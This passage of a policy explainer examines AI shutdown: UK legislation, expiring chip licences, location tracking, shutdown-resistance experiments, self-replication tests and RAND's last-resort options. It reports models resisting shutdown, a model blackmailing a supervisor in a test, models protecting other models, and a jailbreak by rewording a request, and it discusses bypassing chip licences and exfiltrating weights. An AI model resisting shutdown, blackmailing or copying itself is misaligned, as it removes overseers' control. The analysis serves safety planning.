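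The government is right about models that run abroad, which include the most capable ones that British customers use. But the amendment was mainly about machines in Britain, and ministers should not lack the power to stop those just because they cannot stop systems elsewhere. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reports that Clement-Jones called the power a "vital safety net" for halting a runaway system before it compromises national infrastructure. Andrea Miotti, who runs Control AI, had made a similar point in the spring about the use of British data centres for cyberattacks.

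Clement-Jones also argued that ministers lack a clear legal power to order an emergency shutdown. They have no such power written for AI, but the Civil Contingencies Act could plausibly support an order if the threat to the UK were serious enough. The need for preparation is a stronger argument for the amendment, because emergency regulations can require an operator to switch off a data hall immediately but cannot supply missing equipment or staff who have practised the procedure.

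Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the government tabled its own amendment on 19 October to help it establish how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Smith (2026), in the critical commentary *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes the proposed power as a broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and penalise those that refuse. By 24 October the bill had reached its last substantive stage for amendments, and the new clause was due to be debated on 26 October. The clause would make it easier for ministers to find out about a dangerous system, but they would still have to rely on the Civil Contingencies Act to switch one off.

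## Could the chips enforce a shutdown?

A minister or an agency can order a shutdown, but a developer, a data-centre operator or a utility still has to carry it out. Some researchers propose building the enforcement into the chips instead. A chip would run only while it held a valid authorisation, which would expire after a set time. If the authority stopped renewing the authorisation, the chip would shut down wherever it was, without the owner's cooperation. Axios still listed this as a proposal in September 2026.

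### How an expiring licence works

The best-known design comes from *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The report proposes putting a security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would check that the chip has up-to-date software and, where the rules require one, a current operating licence. If either were missing, the module would stop the chip from working. The manufacturer or a regulator would renew the licence periodically.

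Such a licence relies on digital signatures. The issuer signs it with a private key, and each chip holds a matching public key that can confirm a signature but cannot produce one. A renewal would go roughly like this:

1. The chip identifies itself with a secret key stored in its security module. It also generates a random number for this renewal only.
2. The issuer checks that this chip may keep running. It then signs a licence containing the chip's identity, the random number and an allowance, such as seven days of use.
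3. The module checks the signature and the number. A forged licence fails the first check, and an old licence that the owner has saved fails the second.
4. A counter in the module runs down the allowance. An ordinary clock would be less secure, because the owner could set it back.
5. If the counter reaches zero before a new licence arrives, the module blocks the chip.

The random number is a feature of *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), a more secure design built on the same principle.

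A remote "off" command would be simpler than an expiring licence, but an owner could defeat it by disconnecting the chip from the network. With an expiring licence, a disconnected chip eventually stops because it receives no renewals.

The drawback is that a chip keeps running until its current licence expires. Refusing to renew a seven-day licence would probably have been too slow to stop the agents that attacked Hugging Face. A one-hour licence would stop the chips sooner, but an hour-long outage at the issuer would stop them too. Letting chips run longer without renewal protects them from such outages but delays a deliberate shutdown by the same amount.

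In the leased hall, the issuer could withhold renewal from only the chips that the firm uses, without affecting the other tenants. It would first have to know which chips those are, and CNAS accepts that its scheme needs a way to track who owns each one.

### Buterin's weekly signatures

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed a variant in *d/acc* (2025). Industrial-scale AI hardware would contain a trusted chip that let it keep running only if it received weekly signatures from each of three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The same signatures would work for every device, so the bodies could not authorise one machine without authorising all the others.

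Buterin wants to slow AI development everywhere rather than stop a particular system. He wants to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years if near-superintelligent AI began to risk catastrophic damage. He thinks a year of work in "wartime mode" could be worth a hundred years of complacency.

He prefers this to shutdown by legal order because governments tend to exempt their own armed forces, and he considers militaries the most likely source of a disaster involving superintelligence. A shared signature makes exemptions difficult, but it also gives every military a strong reason to oppose the scheme or to obtain chips outside it.

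Buterin would leave consumer devices out, and expects the nuisance of going online every week to discourage anyone from adding them. He admits the scheme is a stopgap, because a task that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in about five years.

His design would be far too broad for the leased hall, because one of the three bodies would have to shut down industrial AI hardware worldwide to stop one firm's agent.

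### Stopping by mistake and failing to stop

Both designs can fail in two ways, but the causes and the scale differ.

| Failure | CNAS: a licence for each chip | Buterin: shared signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Chips stop when they should run | The issuer wrongly refuses a renewal, which affects one owner, or its service breaks down, which affects everyone | Any one of the three bodies fails to sign, and all the hardware stops |
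| Chips run when they should stop | The issuer does not know which chips to refuse, a thief has its signing key, or the owner has tampered with the module | All three bodies keep signing, or owners have tampered with the trusted chip |

Buterin's rule makes a deliberate stop easy, because one body is enough to cause it. It makes an accidental stop easy for the same reason. Suppose that each body signs on time in 99.9 per cent of weeks and that their failures are independent. The chance that all three sign on time for a whole year is

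0.999^(3 × 52) ≈ 86 per cent.

That leaves about a 1 in 7 chance of at least one accidental worldwide stop each year. If two signatures out of three were enough, the chance would fall to about 1 in 6,400.

The two-signature rule would make it harder to stop the chips deliberately. If each of the three bodies independently had an even chance of refusing to sign in an emergency, the three-signature rule would stop the chips seven times out of eight, because one refusal would be enough. The two-signature rule would require two refusals and stop them only half the time. The bodies could instead keep the three-signature rule and publish each signature several days early so that a short fault did no harm, but a deliberate stop would then take several days longer.

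CNAS's design depends more on a single issuer's judgement. If the issuer misjudged one customer, the damage would be limited, but a government could press the issuer to keep a favoured company's chips running, and there would be no second institution to refuse.

### What else a halt would require

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, list what governments would need in order to halt dangerous AI work. All three work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies catastrophic risks from AI. They rate a measure's readiness "high" if it faces no technological hurdles, "medium" if it needs significant work, and "low" if it lacks even a working prototype. Three of their categories are most directly relevant to a shutdown.

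| Category | Rated high | Rated low |
|---|---|---|
| Chip location | Tracking shipments, inspecting data centres | Location tracking built into the hardware |
| Use of computing power | Monitoring or restricting it at the data centre | Monitoring or restricting it through features of the hardware |
| Limits on spread | Controlling access to models, limiting open release | Models that run only on particular hardware |

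The measures that Barnett and colleagues rate high mostly rely on inspectors, records and equipment at the data centre. They give low ratings to measures that rely on special features of the chips, and these measures, including both licensing schemes, belong in the second row. A licence would help little with the third row, because it would not affect a copy of the weights running on ordinary chips. Making a model run only on licensed hardware would close that gap, but they rate that technology low as well.

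CNAS sounds more optimistic. It notes that AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia already sell chips with many of the necessary features, and that Google uses such features to check remotely that the chips in its data centres haven't been compromised. The two assessments are compatible, because the parts can exist before anyone has combined them into a system that withstands attack. In January 2024, CNAS estimated that building such a system would take leading firms between 18 months and four years. The 18 months would have ended in July 2025, when Barnett and colleagues published their low ratings.

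### Old chips and determined owners

Chips already in data centres would lack the new module even if manufacturers started adding it to new chips tomorrow. CNAS suggests a partial remedy for some of them, in which the manufacturer adds an early form of licence by updating the firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip. The research behind *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* also began with a firmware version because it was the quickest to introduce. The 2025 design replaces that version because a skilled attacker with physical access might be able to bypass it by defeating a single point.

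Older chips would also matter less as total computing power grew. Barnett and colleagues cite a forecast that the world's AI computing power would increase tenfold in two years. If every new chip made during such a period had a licence module, older chips would provide only a tenth of the total by the end. Withholding licences would then cut computing power by 90 per cent, the lower end of Buterin's target. It would be much less effective against an escaped agent, because running a trained model takes only a small fraction of the computing power that would remain.

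An owner may also try to remove or bypass the module. CNAS concedes that commercial security features are not usually built to resist a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. It suggests that if inspectors can visit occasionally, a casing that permanently shows signs of tampering may be enough to deter an owner who wants to hide the cheating. If inspectors cannot visit, the chip itself has to withstand the attack, which is much harder to achieve.

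*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes putting thousands of small security blocks in every chip, with each block checking separately for a valid licence. Disabling one block would therefore help an attacker very little. The blocks could still share a design flaw, and anyone who stole the issuer's signing key could produce licences that all of them would accept.

In a loss-of-control emergency, the owner may well support the authority, as OpenAI did in July 2026. An agent that can act only through a network cannot open a chip, but it could try to break into the issuer and steal the signing key. The issuer's security might therefore matter more than the chip's casing.

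### Nvidia, China and the dispute over back doors

Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, rejected the idea in August 2025. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., wrote that the company's processors "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". He listed equipment that contains Nvidia chips, including CT scanners and air-traffic radar. According to GamingOnLinux's *NVIDIA say no to adding backdoors and killswitches in their GPUs* (2025), he called such features "a gift to hackers and hostile actors".

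Both proposals cover only data-centre or industrial AI hardware, which partly answers this objection. A flaw in the licence module would not switch off a CT scanner, though it could interrupt hospital software running in a data centre.

CNAS also says its scheme is not a back door, because the licence would be public and involve no secret monitoring. Another CNAS paper (2024) contrasts Apple's Secure Enclave with the Clipper chip. The Secure Enclave, a security module in iPhones and MacBooks, lets only legitimate software start the device and helps deter theft. The Clipper chip, designed by the US National Security Agency, had a built-in back door that let officials read private data.

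This comparison is persuasive about privacy, since a licence module doesn't need access to what the chip is computing, but less so about reliability. Reber is also concerned about hackers switching off the hardware, and a public mechanism can have flaws just as a secret one can. CNAS recommends public prizes for finding weaknesses, and trials in less risky settings before governments rely on the chips. These precautions are sensible, but they cannot rule out a flaw that affects every chip of the same design.

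Nvidia also had a commercial reason for its statement. Shortly before, the Cyberspace Administration of China had summoned the company over alleged security risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules. The regulator claimed that American experts had revealed tracking and remote-shutdown technology in Nvidia's chips. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) reports that Nvidia denied the claim.

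The episode shows how buyers abroad might react to chips that really had such a feature, since suspicion alone led to a summons. CNAS replies that only a few allied countries control the supply chain for the most advanced chips, so buyers would have few alternatives. That may hold for some time, but it also gives a distrustful government a reason to develop its own chips. Buterin's design should be easier for other countries to accept, because no country could use it to switch off a rival's chips while keeping its own running. Countries would still have to trust the hardware, and he suggests random inspections to check it.

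### Finding a chip and stopping it

The US government has made more progress on the narrower goal of locating exported chips, mainly to prevent smuggling to China.

A company can check a chip's location by timing its replies. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a chip answers within one millisecond, it can be at most 100 kilometres away:

maximum distance = 200 km per ms × 1 ms ÷ 2 = 100 km.

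The owner can delay a reply to make the chip seem further away, but cannot make the reply arrive faster than the signal travels. The chip also has to sign its reply with a secret key, or another machine close by could answer in its place. Real connections are slower and less direct than the ideal, which limits accuracy. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is good enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to pick out one building in a cluster of data centres.

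On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power) outside the United States to use its location tool, Fleet Intelligence (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). The tool already covered more than 100,000 processors. It locates processors using communication delays and data from the servers (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026). Nvidia gave no start date, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that it disclosed no penalties for customers who fail to comply.

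Congress was close to making some form of tracking compulsory. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House's committee on China, said in the Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that the bill would implement location verification. But the amended text did not oblige manufacturers to add location tracking or a remote off switch, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). The Congressional Budget Office expected in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) that on-site audits or legal attestations might be enough to comply.

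By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to include the Act in the annual defence bill, which had yet to pass. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the Act would require exported AI chips to have either location tracking or a way to monitor inventory. She adds that Nvidia and other companies had earlier called tracking untested and possibly infeasible. Nvidia has since changed its mind about tracking, but neither its new requirement nor the Act would give anyone the means to switch a chip off.

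Fleet Intelligence could not enforce a shutdown in its present form. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes it as a program on the server that only reads data and sends it to Nvidia. If an owner removed the program, Nvidia could no longer monitor the chip, but the chip would keep working, whereas a licensed chip would stop if it lost contact.

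A chip's location also does not show who is using it or for what, as TecnoAndroid points out, because customers can rent it from another country. The chips in the leased hall would pass a location check every day, since they are where they should be. Once investigators had traced the agent to particular chips, they could use a location record to find roughly where those chips were, but they would still need the data-centre operator to switch off the racks.

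## Would a shutdown reach the system?

Switching off the right racks may not stop the system, because it might interfere with the shutdown or a copy might be running elsewhere. Researchers have tested whether AI systems resist shutdown in some detail since 2025. Whether copies can run elsewhere depends mostly on how much hardware the model needs and who holds its weights.

### Why a system might resist

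*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's summary of the theory: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A machine sent for coffee fails if someone switches it off on the way. It therefore has a reason to stay on, although nobody gave it that goal and it need not fear anything. The same reasoning applies to almost any task. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, because very different goals lead to the same intermediate step.

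Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that a system's reason to stay on need not be decisive. The system may also have the goal of respecting people's wishes, which would conflict with resisting a shutdown. A catastrophe would also set back many goals. These are fair objections to the claim that capable systems will resist shutdown, but developers still have to make sure that a system's reasons to stop outweigh its reasons to carry on.

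Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues described one way to do so in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). A robot is considering an action and is unsure whether the person it works for would want it. It can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide. Suppose it sees a 60 per cent chance that the action is worth 10 to the person and a 40 per cent chance that it costs the person 10. Acting at once is worth, on average,

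0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.

Switching itself off is worth 0. If it waits, a person who always decides correctly will allow the good action and block the bad one, which is worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The robot does best by leaving the switch alone, because the person knows something it does not. The benefit of waiting for the person's decision disappears if the robot is certain what the person wants, and shrinks if the person makes mistakes. If the person decides correctly with probability p, waiting is worth 10p − 4, which is better than acting at once only when p is above 0.6. A robot that trusted its own judgement much more than its overseer's would have a reason to bypass the switch.

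The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a less encouraging result, which Thorstad sets out. Under six assumptions about how an agent chooses, it will try to prevent a shutdown if it prefers what it expects to happen if it stays on, and try to cause one if it prefers what it expects to follow a shutdown. One assumption is that the agent does not mind tampering with the switch as such. A developer could therefore avoid the result by training a strong aversion to tampering into the agent, if that training worked reliably.

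Conitzer explores an unusual design in which the system's main goal is to shut itself down and useful work comes second. The system would run inside a weak inner sandbox, with an off switch just outside it and a much stronger sandbox around both. If the system gained any dangerous capability, it could reach the switch and would turn itself off. Conitzer warns that the system might first create other systems to make sure it stayed off, or that its owners might respond to each shutdown by strengthening the inner sandbox until the safeguard no longer worked.

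### Palisade's experiments

Palisade Research, a US research group, ran the best-known experiments on resistance to shutdown. As Thorstad recounts, Palisade asked 13 leading models to solve a series of maths problems, using a command to fetch each new one. Partway through, the model received a notice that using the command again would shut it down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

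Instructions greatly changed how often the models resisted shutdown. When Palisade told them to comply, the rate fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67 per cent of runs when told to shut down even if this interfered with its task. Its rate fell to 2 per cent only when Palisade told it to put shutdown above "literally any other instruction".

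TRT World's *Advanced AI models show "survival-like" behaviours, researchers warn* (2025) suggested that models might be developing a "survival drive". Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind had already proposed a simpler explanation, that the instructions conflicted. The user had told the model to finish the maths and also to accept a shutdown that would prevent it from finishing.

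They tested this by building a similar environment for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without advance warning about shutdown, the model complied immediately in only 7 per cent of 1,000 runs. In about a third of the others, it wrote in its reasoning that the notice might be part of the puzzle. When they told it clearly that shutdown took precedence and how to proceed, it complied every time. It still complied every time when they added that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model, as did o3 and OpenAI's o4-mini. All three models also complied when the request came after they had finished the maths.

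Palisade's researchers agree that the models were mainly trying to complete the task, and say they never claimed to have found a survival instinct. They reply that their own clear instructions did not stop every model from resisting. They also point out that the right prompt can remove almost any behaviour, but that this does not explain why the behaviour arose.

The DeepMind explanation fits the maths experiment well, but it is less reassuring about real agents, because an operator cannot foresee every conflict between a task and an order to stop. Thorstad adds that the maths task involved no serious harm, and that after clear instructions the problem was largely limited to one of the 13 models. The experiment shows that a model's tendency to finish a task can override a shutdown notice, but it is weak evidence about what a system would do in a catastrophe.

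An unfinished task may not explain every case in which a model resists shutdown. In a 2025 test by Anthropic, its Claude 4 model read fictional emails and learned that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Most of the models Anthropic tested still resorted to blackmail when Anthropic gave them no goal that conflicted with the fictional company's. Anthropic suspected several causes, including faulty reasoning and the models' suspicion of the set-up.

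### A larger test with requests that models could verify

Even an obedient agent has good reason to question an order to stop, because the order might be fake. It should not abandon its work whenever a web page contains such an order. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by giving models a tool that checks whether a request carries the trusted operator's digital signature.

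The researchers took records of agents at work, inserted a shutdown request, and recorded what the model did next. The tasks came from two software benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and from SWE-chat, a collection of real developer sessions. Seven models each faced 50 tasks from each source, with six kinds of request at ten points in the work, for a total of 63,000 tests. Refusing, postponing and carrying on with the task all counted as non-compliance.

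Overall, models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of tests on SWE-bench, 1.4 per cent on SWE-chat and 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench. The table gives the Terminal-Bench results by model, along with results from an earlier version of the test in which models could not verify the request. The last column shows how often a model stopped when it found a fake request in a file or query result, which it also could not verify.

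| Model | Did not comply, could verify | Did not comply, could not verify | Obeyed a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

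Without verification, a model that readily obeys its operator may also obey an impostor. Gemini 3.1 Pro ignored few genuine shutdown requests but stopped for 26 of the 32 fake ones. Claude Fable 5 ignored nearly all the fake requests, but also almost a quarter of the genuine ones. Once it could check signatures, it complied with every genuine request on this benchmark. Signed shutdown requests therefore look like a worthwhile precaution that takes little effort, provided the operator keeps the signing key safe.

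Signatures did not completely solve the problem. On SWE-chat, about 61 per cent of the non-compliant responses came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. Some models tried to finish the task first. Kimi K3 received a budget warning with an instruction to terminate immediately, but treated it as a reason to hurry: "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". Other disobedience was slight. In about 18 per cent of the annotated non-compliant responses on SWE-chat, the model agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone.

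Most non-compliant models on the two benchmarks issued the next command without refusing, so a monitor that looked only for explicit refusals would miss them. Even a low failure rate can leave some agents running when there are many of them. If all of the roughly 1,200 agents that used the unauthorised message board in July had received a request to stop, a failure rate of 0.3 per cent would have left about four running, and a rate of 11.7 per cent about 140.

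These results are better evidence about ordinary work than those from Palisade's maths puzzle, but they cover only software tasks and a model's response to one request. Biyani and colleagues blocked the commands that models proposed, so they did not test whether a model would interfere with a real off switch. A model that manipulated its operator into never asking it to stop would get a perfect score. Models may also have recognised the benchmark tests as tests. Two AI judges rated the benchmark transcripts as very likely to be evaluations and the SWE-chat transcripts as less likely.

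Resistance might also come from a different AI system. Fortune (2026) reported on a University of California study in which models acted to preserve other models, and did so more often when they had information that other models existed in the scenario. The researchers suggested a general aversion to harming other agents, "or perhaps something resembling AI solidarity". If this behaviour carried over to real deployments, it could weaken a shutdown system that relies on an AI monitor, as OpenAI's does.

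In all these experiments, the model is asked to stop, but a company carrying out a shutdown order can end the model's processes without its cooperation. Resistance can defeat a shutdown only if the system can affect the people or computers that carry it out, or keep running on other hardware.

### Why training needs a large site and running a model does not

Training a frontier model is too big a job for a small site. Take a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in SB 1047 and the FRONTIER Act. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip introduced in 2022, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a standard server holds eight. If the chips achieve 40 per cent of their maximum speed, one server would need

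10²⁶ ÷ (8 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 3.1 × 10¹⁰ seconds,

or about 990 years. A cluster of 100,000 chips, which is 12,500 of these servers, would finish in about 29 days.

Each server processes part of the training data, and the servers must combine their results frequently before continuing, so a slow connection delays them all. Developers therefore put the chips close together, or link a few large sites with very fast connections. Disconnecting one of those sites would at least interrupt the training run.

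Running the finished model takes much less hardware, because one copy can answer a request without consulting the others. Suppose that a model has one trillion parameters, another name for weights, and that each takes up four bits of storage. The whole model needs

10¹² × 4 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 0.5 × 10¹² bytes = 0.5 terabytes.

A server with eight H100 chips has 640 gigabytes of memory, 80 on each chip. The model fits in one server, leaving about 140 gigabytes for the text it is working on. Servers with newer chips have more than twice as much memory. A large training cluster may hold 25,000 such servers, and any one of them could run the model.

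Compressing a model to four bits per parameter can make it slightly less accurate. At 16 bits, a common uncompressed format, a trillion-parameter model would take up 2 terabytes and need four H100 servers. Developers of closed models rarely publish the models' sizes, and the largest may well exceed a trillion parameters. But even a model with five trillion parameters would need only a handful of servers at four bits.

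One H100 server draws up to about 10 kilowatts, less than three American homes use at peak demand, so an inspector could easily overlook it. But a single server could not serve millions of customers or run a very large number of agents quickly, so closing the big sites would still limit what a hidden copy of the system could do.

### Copies outside the developer's control

Anyone can download a model with published weights, so copies may already be on thousands of machines, and users can remove the model's safeguards by training it further. Published estimates of how far the best open models lag behind the best closed ones have ranged from about three months to about a year. If a closed model is dangerous because of its general ability, an open model may therefore reach the same level within about a year. Shutting down the closed model would give people some time, which could be valuable,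 but it would not remove the capability for good.

Qwen 3.8 27B, the least compliant model in the table above, has openly available weights. At four bits each, its 27 billion parameters take up about 13.5 gigabytes and fit on a single high-end gaming graphics card. The model is much smaller than a frontier model and presumably less dangerous, but if someone ran it as an agent at home and it ignored a request to stop, closing data centres would not affect it.

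Location can also protect a copy. A government can order a domestic company to stop a model that the company runs abroad, but it has no such authority over a foreign company in a foreign building. The British government made a similar point when it rejected the Lords' proposal. Gruetzemacher concludes that dealing with a system established across borders requires either international coordination or violating other countries' sovereignty. Chip licences could in principle stop hardware abroad, but no such scheme exists.

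The hardest case is an AI system that copies itself. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University reported that an agent based on Meta's Llama 3.1 70B created a separate running copy of itself in 50 per cent of trials, and one based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B did so in 90 per cent. The experiment does not support so strong a title, because the agents had access to their own weights and suitable hardware, and the researchers had told them to replicate. To escape, a closed model would have to get its weights past the developer's security and then find and keep a machine powerful enough to run them.

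In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute tested these stages separately in an evaluation called RepliBench. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of 20 groups of tasks. With the hardest versions of the tasks, that fell to nine groups. Models could rent cloud servers and copy weights from weakly protected systems, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last.

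Both evaluations are now too old to show what current models can do. Even so, as far as the published accounts show, the agents that spread through Hugging Face's machines in July 2026 did not copy their weights to those machines. They depended on models running at OpenAI, so OpenAI could stop them by shutting those models down. An agent can therefore act on many machines and still be easy to stop, as long as its weights stay in one place.

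The size of the weights gives the developer some protection. Copying half a terabyte (4 × 10¹² bits) over a connection of one gigabit a second takes about 67 minutes, little more than twice the half-hour that OpenAI allows itself to assess a severe alarm. If the developer limits outgoing traffic to 10 megabits a second, copying takes about four and a half days, which gives a monitor far more time to notice.

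### When closing large sites would work

The concentration of hardware therefore makes a shutdown effective against some systems and nearly useless against others.

| Case | Would closing large sites stop it? |
|---|---|
| A training run in progress | Yes, though versions saved along the way could still run elsewhere |
| A service with millions of users | Largely, if the order covers every major site that runs it |
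| Closed weights on known hardware | Yes, if the list of machines is complete |
| Closed weights that someone has stolen or an agent has copied | No, because a few hidden servers are enough |
| Openly published weights | No, although fewer copies could run at once |
| A model run by a foreign company abroad | Only if the other government cooperates |

The agent in the leased hall starts in the third row, but it would move to the fourth if it copied its weights to a server rented elsewhere, because closing the hall would then leave it running. The best time to order the shutdown is therefore early, although the evidence against the agent is weakest then.

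If copies have already spread, Gruetzemacher recommends targeting what the system needs to operate. He thinks it would need data centres, networks, electricity, factories and autonomous robots worldwide. After stopping the system's activity, responders would still have to remove the remaining copies before restoring power and connections, because dormant copies could start up again.

### RAND's options against a system that has spread

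Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined three last resorts for RAND. He assumed that a dangerous system had spread around the world, or was about to, and posed an imminent and catastrophic threat. He considered only measures with global reach that the United States might carry out alone and at short notice. Where the targets are known, he thinks cutting power to a data-centre cluster or a region would probably be better than these measures, though responders would also have to deal with backup power.

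Vermeer's most drastic option is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the ground. Each explosion would produce an electromagnetic pulse that could damage electronics below, but the strongest part of the pulse would cover only about 100,000 square kilometres. He estimates that covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 detonations. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Even then, the result would be uncertain, because a windowless building with metal siding reduces the pulse about tenfold, and large data centres may be similarly shielded.

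The pulse would probably do more damage to the power grid, which people would need in order to fight back. Other nuclear states might also mistake the detonations for a first strike and retaliate. Vermeer concludes that the option is unlikely to be viable.

The aim of shutting down the internet would be to stop the AI system from spreading and its copies from coordinating, but the internet has no central switch. The US government would have more influence over the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses, because nine of the 12 organisations running its root servers have their headquarters in the United States. But other computers keep copies of the records, so it would take about a day for most lookups to fail. Even then, an AI system could use the numerical addresses directly.

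Cutting physical connections would be more robust but much harder. There are more than 1,500 exchange points and 600 active or planned undersea cables, as well as satellites and private networks. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and key groups of cables might disrupt most traffic, though some would take another route. It would also disrupt finance, public safety and other essential services. Every copy of the system would survive on its own machine, and people would have to find those copies without using the internet to coordinate.

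Vermeer's remaining option is to fight the system with other AI. One kind of program would spread from machine to machine and use up the computing power the system needed, and another would find copies of the system and delete them. The defenders would have an advantage because they could use whole data centres, while the rogue system might have to use whatever hardware it could find. But a program capable of defeating the system might need so much independence that people could lose control of it as well. Vermeer thinks this approach is more likely to work than the others, but nobody has built such tools and he calls them highly speculative.

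He recommends that governments plan coordinated local, national and regional responses before a crisis, because the United States alone probably could not stop such a system.

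## What would a mistaken shutdown cost?

Closing one data hall or withdrawing one model is far milder than RAND's last resorts, but it still cuts off service to people who have nothing to do with the danger. If the alarm was false, they lose that service without any benefit to safety.

### Who else loses service

A data-centre shutdown can stop any work that runs in the building. A-Team Insight's *Why an AI ‘Kill Switch’ Is Harder Than It Sounds*, written for the financial industry, lists trading systems, market data and settlement (the exchange of money and securities after a trade) among the services that may share infrastructure with the target. In the leased hall, another tenant might store a hospital's patient records or run a utility's repair scheduling. Switching off only the firm's racks would keep those services running, unless they depend on something in those racks.

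A shutdown may also disrupt the targeted AI system less than other services in the same data centre. A-Team Insight points out that a well-built application moves to another region when one site fails, and that jobs an agent has already started may continue after its model stops. A hospital system at the same site without such protection would go down.

Withdrawing a model leaves the data centre running but affects customers everywhere at once. Darren Guccione, who runs Keeper Security, says in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that smaller companies are more exposed because large ones can afford to invest in a wider range of models.

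### The Amazon outage of October 2025

Accidental outages give some idea of how much disruption a mistaken shutdown could cause. On 20 October 2025, two automated systems at Amazon Web Services, a cloud provider, tried to update the same data at the same time. The resulting outage disrupted Snapchat, the payment app Venmo, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and Ring's smart-home devices. Its effects lasted up to 12 hours, according to the Casualty Actuarial Society.

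CyberCube, which models cyber risk for insurers, estimated that the outage affected nearly 70,000 organisations and would cost insurers between $38 million and $581 million, or roughly $540 to $8,300 per organisation. CyberCube thought the low end more likely because the outage was short, Amazon would probably reimburse customers, and some firms would not claim.

These figures are estimates from a model of how cloud failures affect insured companies, made three days after the outage, not a count of claims. They also leave out uninsured losses. Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Cloud Outage Exposes Corporate Risk of Vendor Dependency* notes that cyber policies typically have a waiting period before they cover losses from another company's failure. The total cost was presumably higher, perhaps much higher. An ordered shutdown could also last longer, since it would end only when officials were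 satisfied.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

The US government's order of June 2026 shows what customers lose when a model disappears, whether or not the order was a mistake. Legion LegalTech, an American company with developers in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. According to Business Today (2026), its complaint called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the company was preparing to seek an injunction. Applicants for an injunction normally have to claim irreparable harm, so the wording is weak evidence of how much damage Legion suffered.

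Anthropic kept its other models available, so many customers could presumably switch to a somewhat weaker one, though switching would still have been disruptive. Chandrakant Agrawal, who runs the software company AppSquadz, told NDTV's *90 Minutes To Shutdown* that companies can lose whole processes they have redesigned around AI.

The order also took a tool away from people who defend computer systems. According to CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, the jailbreak behind the order involved researchers asking Fable 5 to review insecure code for security problems. It refused, and they then asked it to "fix this code". The security expert Katie Moussouris read the research and concluded that the export controls harmed US cybersecurity, since finding and fixing flaws is ordinary defensive work. In a real AI-driven attack, withdrawing a widely used model could hamper the hospitals' security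 teams just when they needed it.

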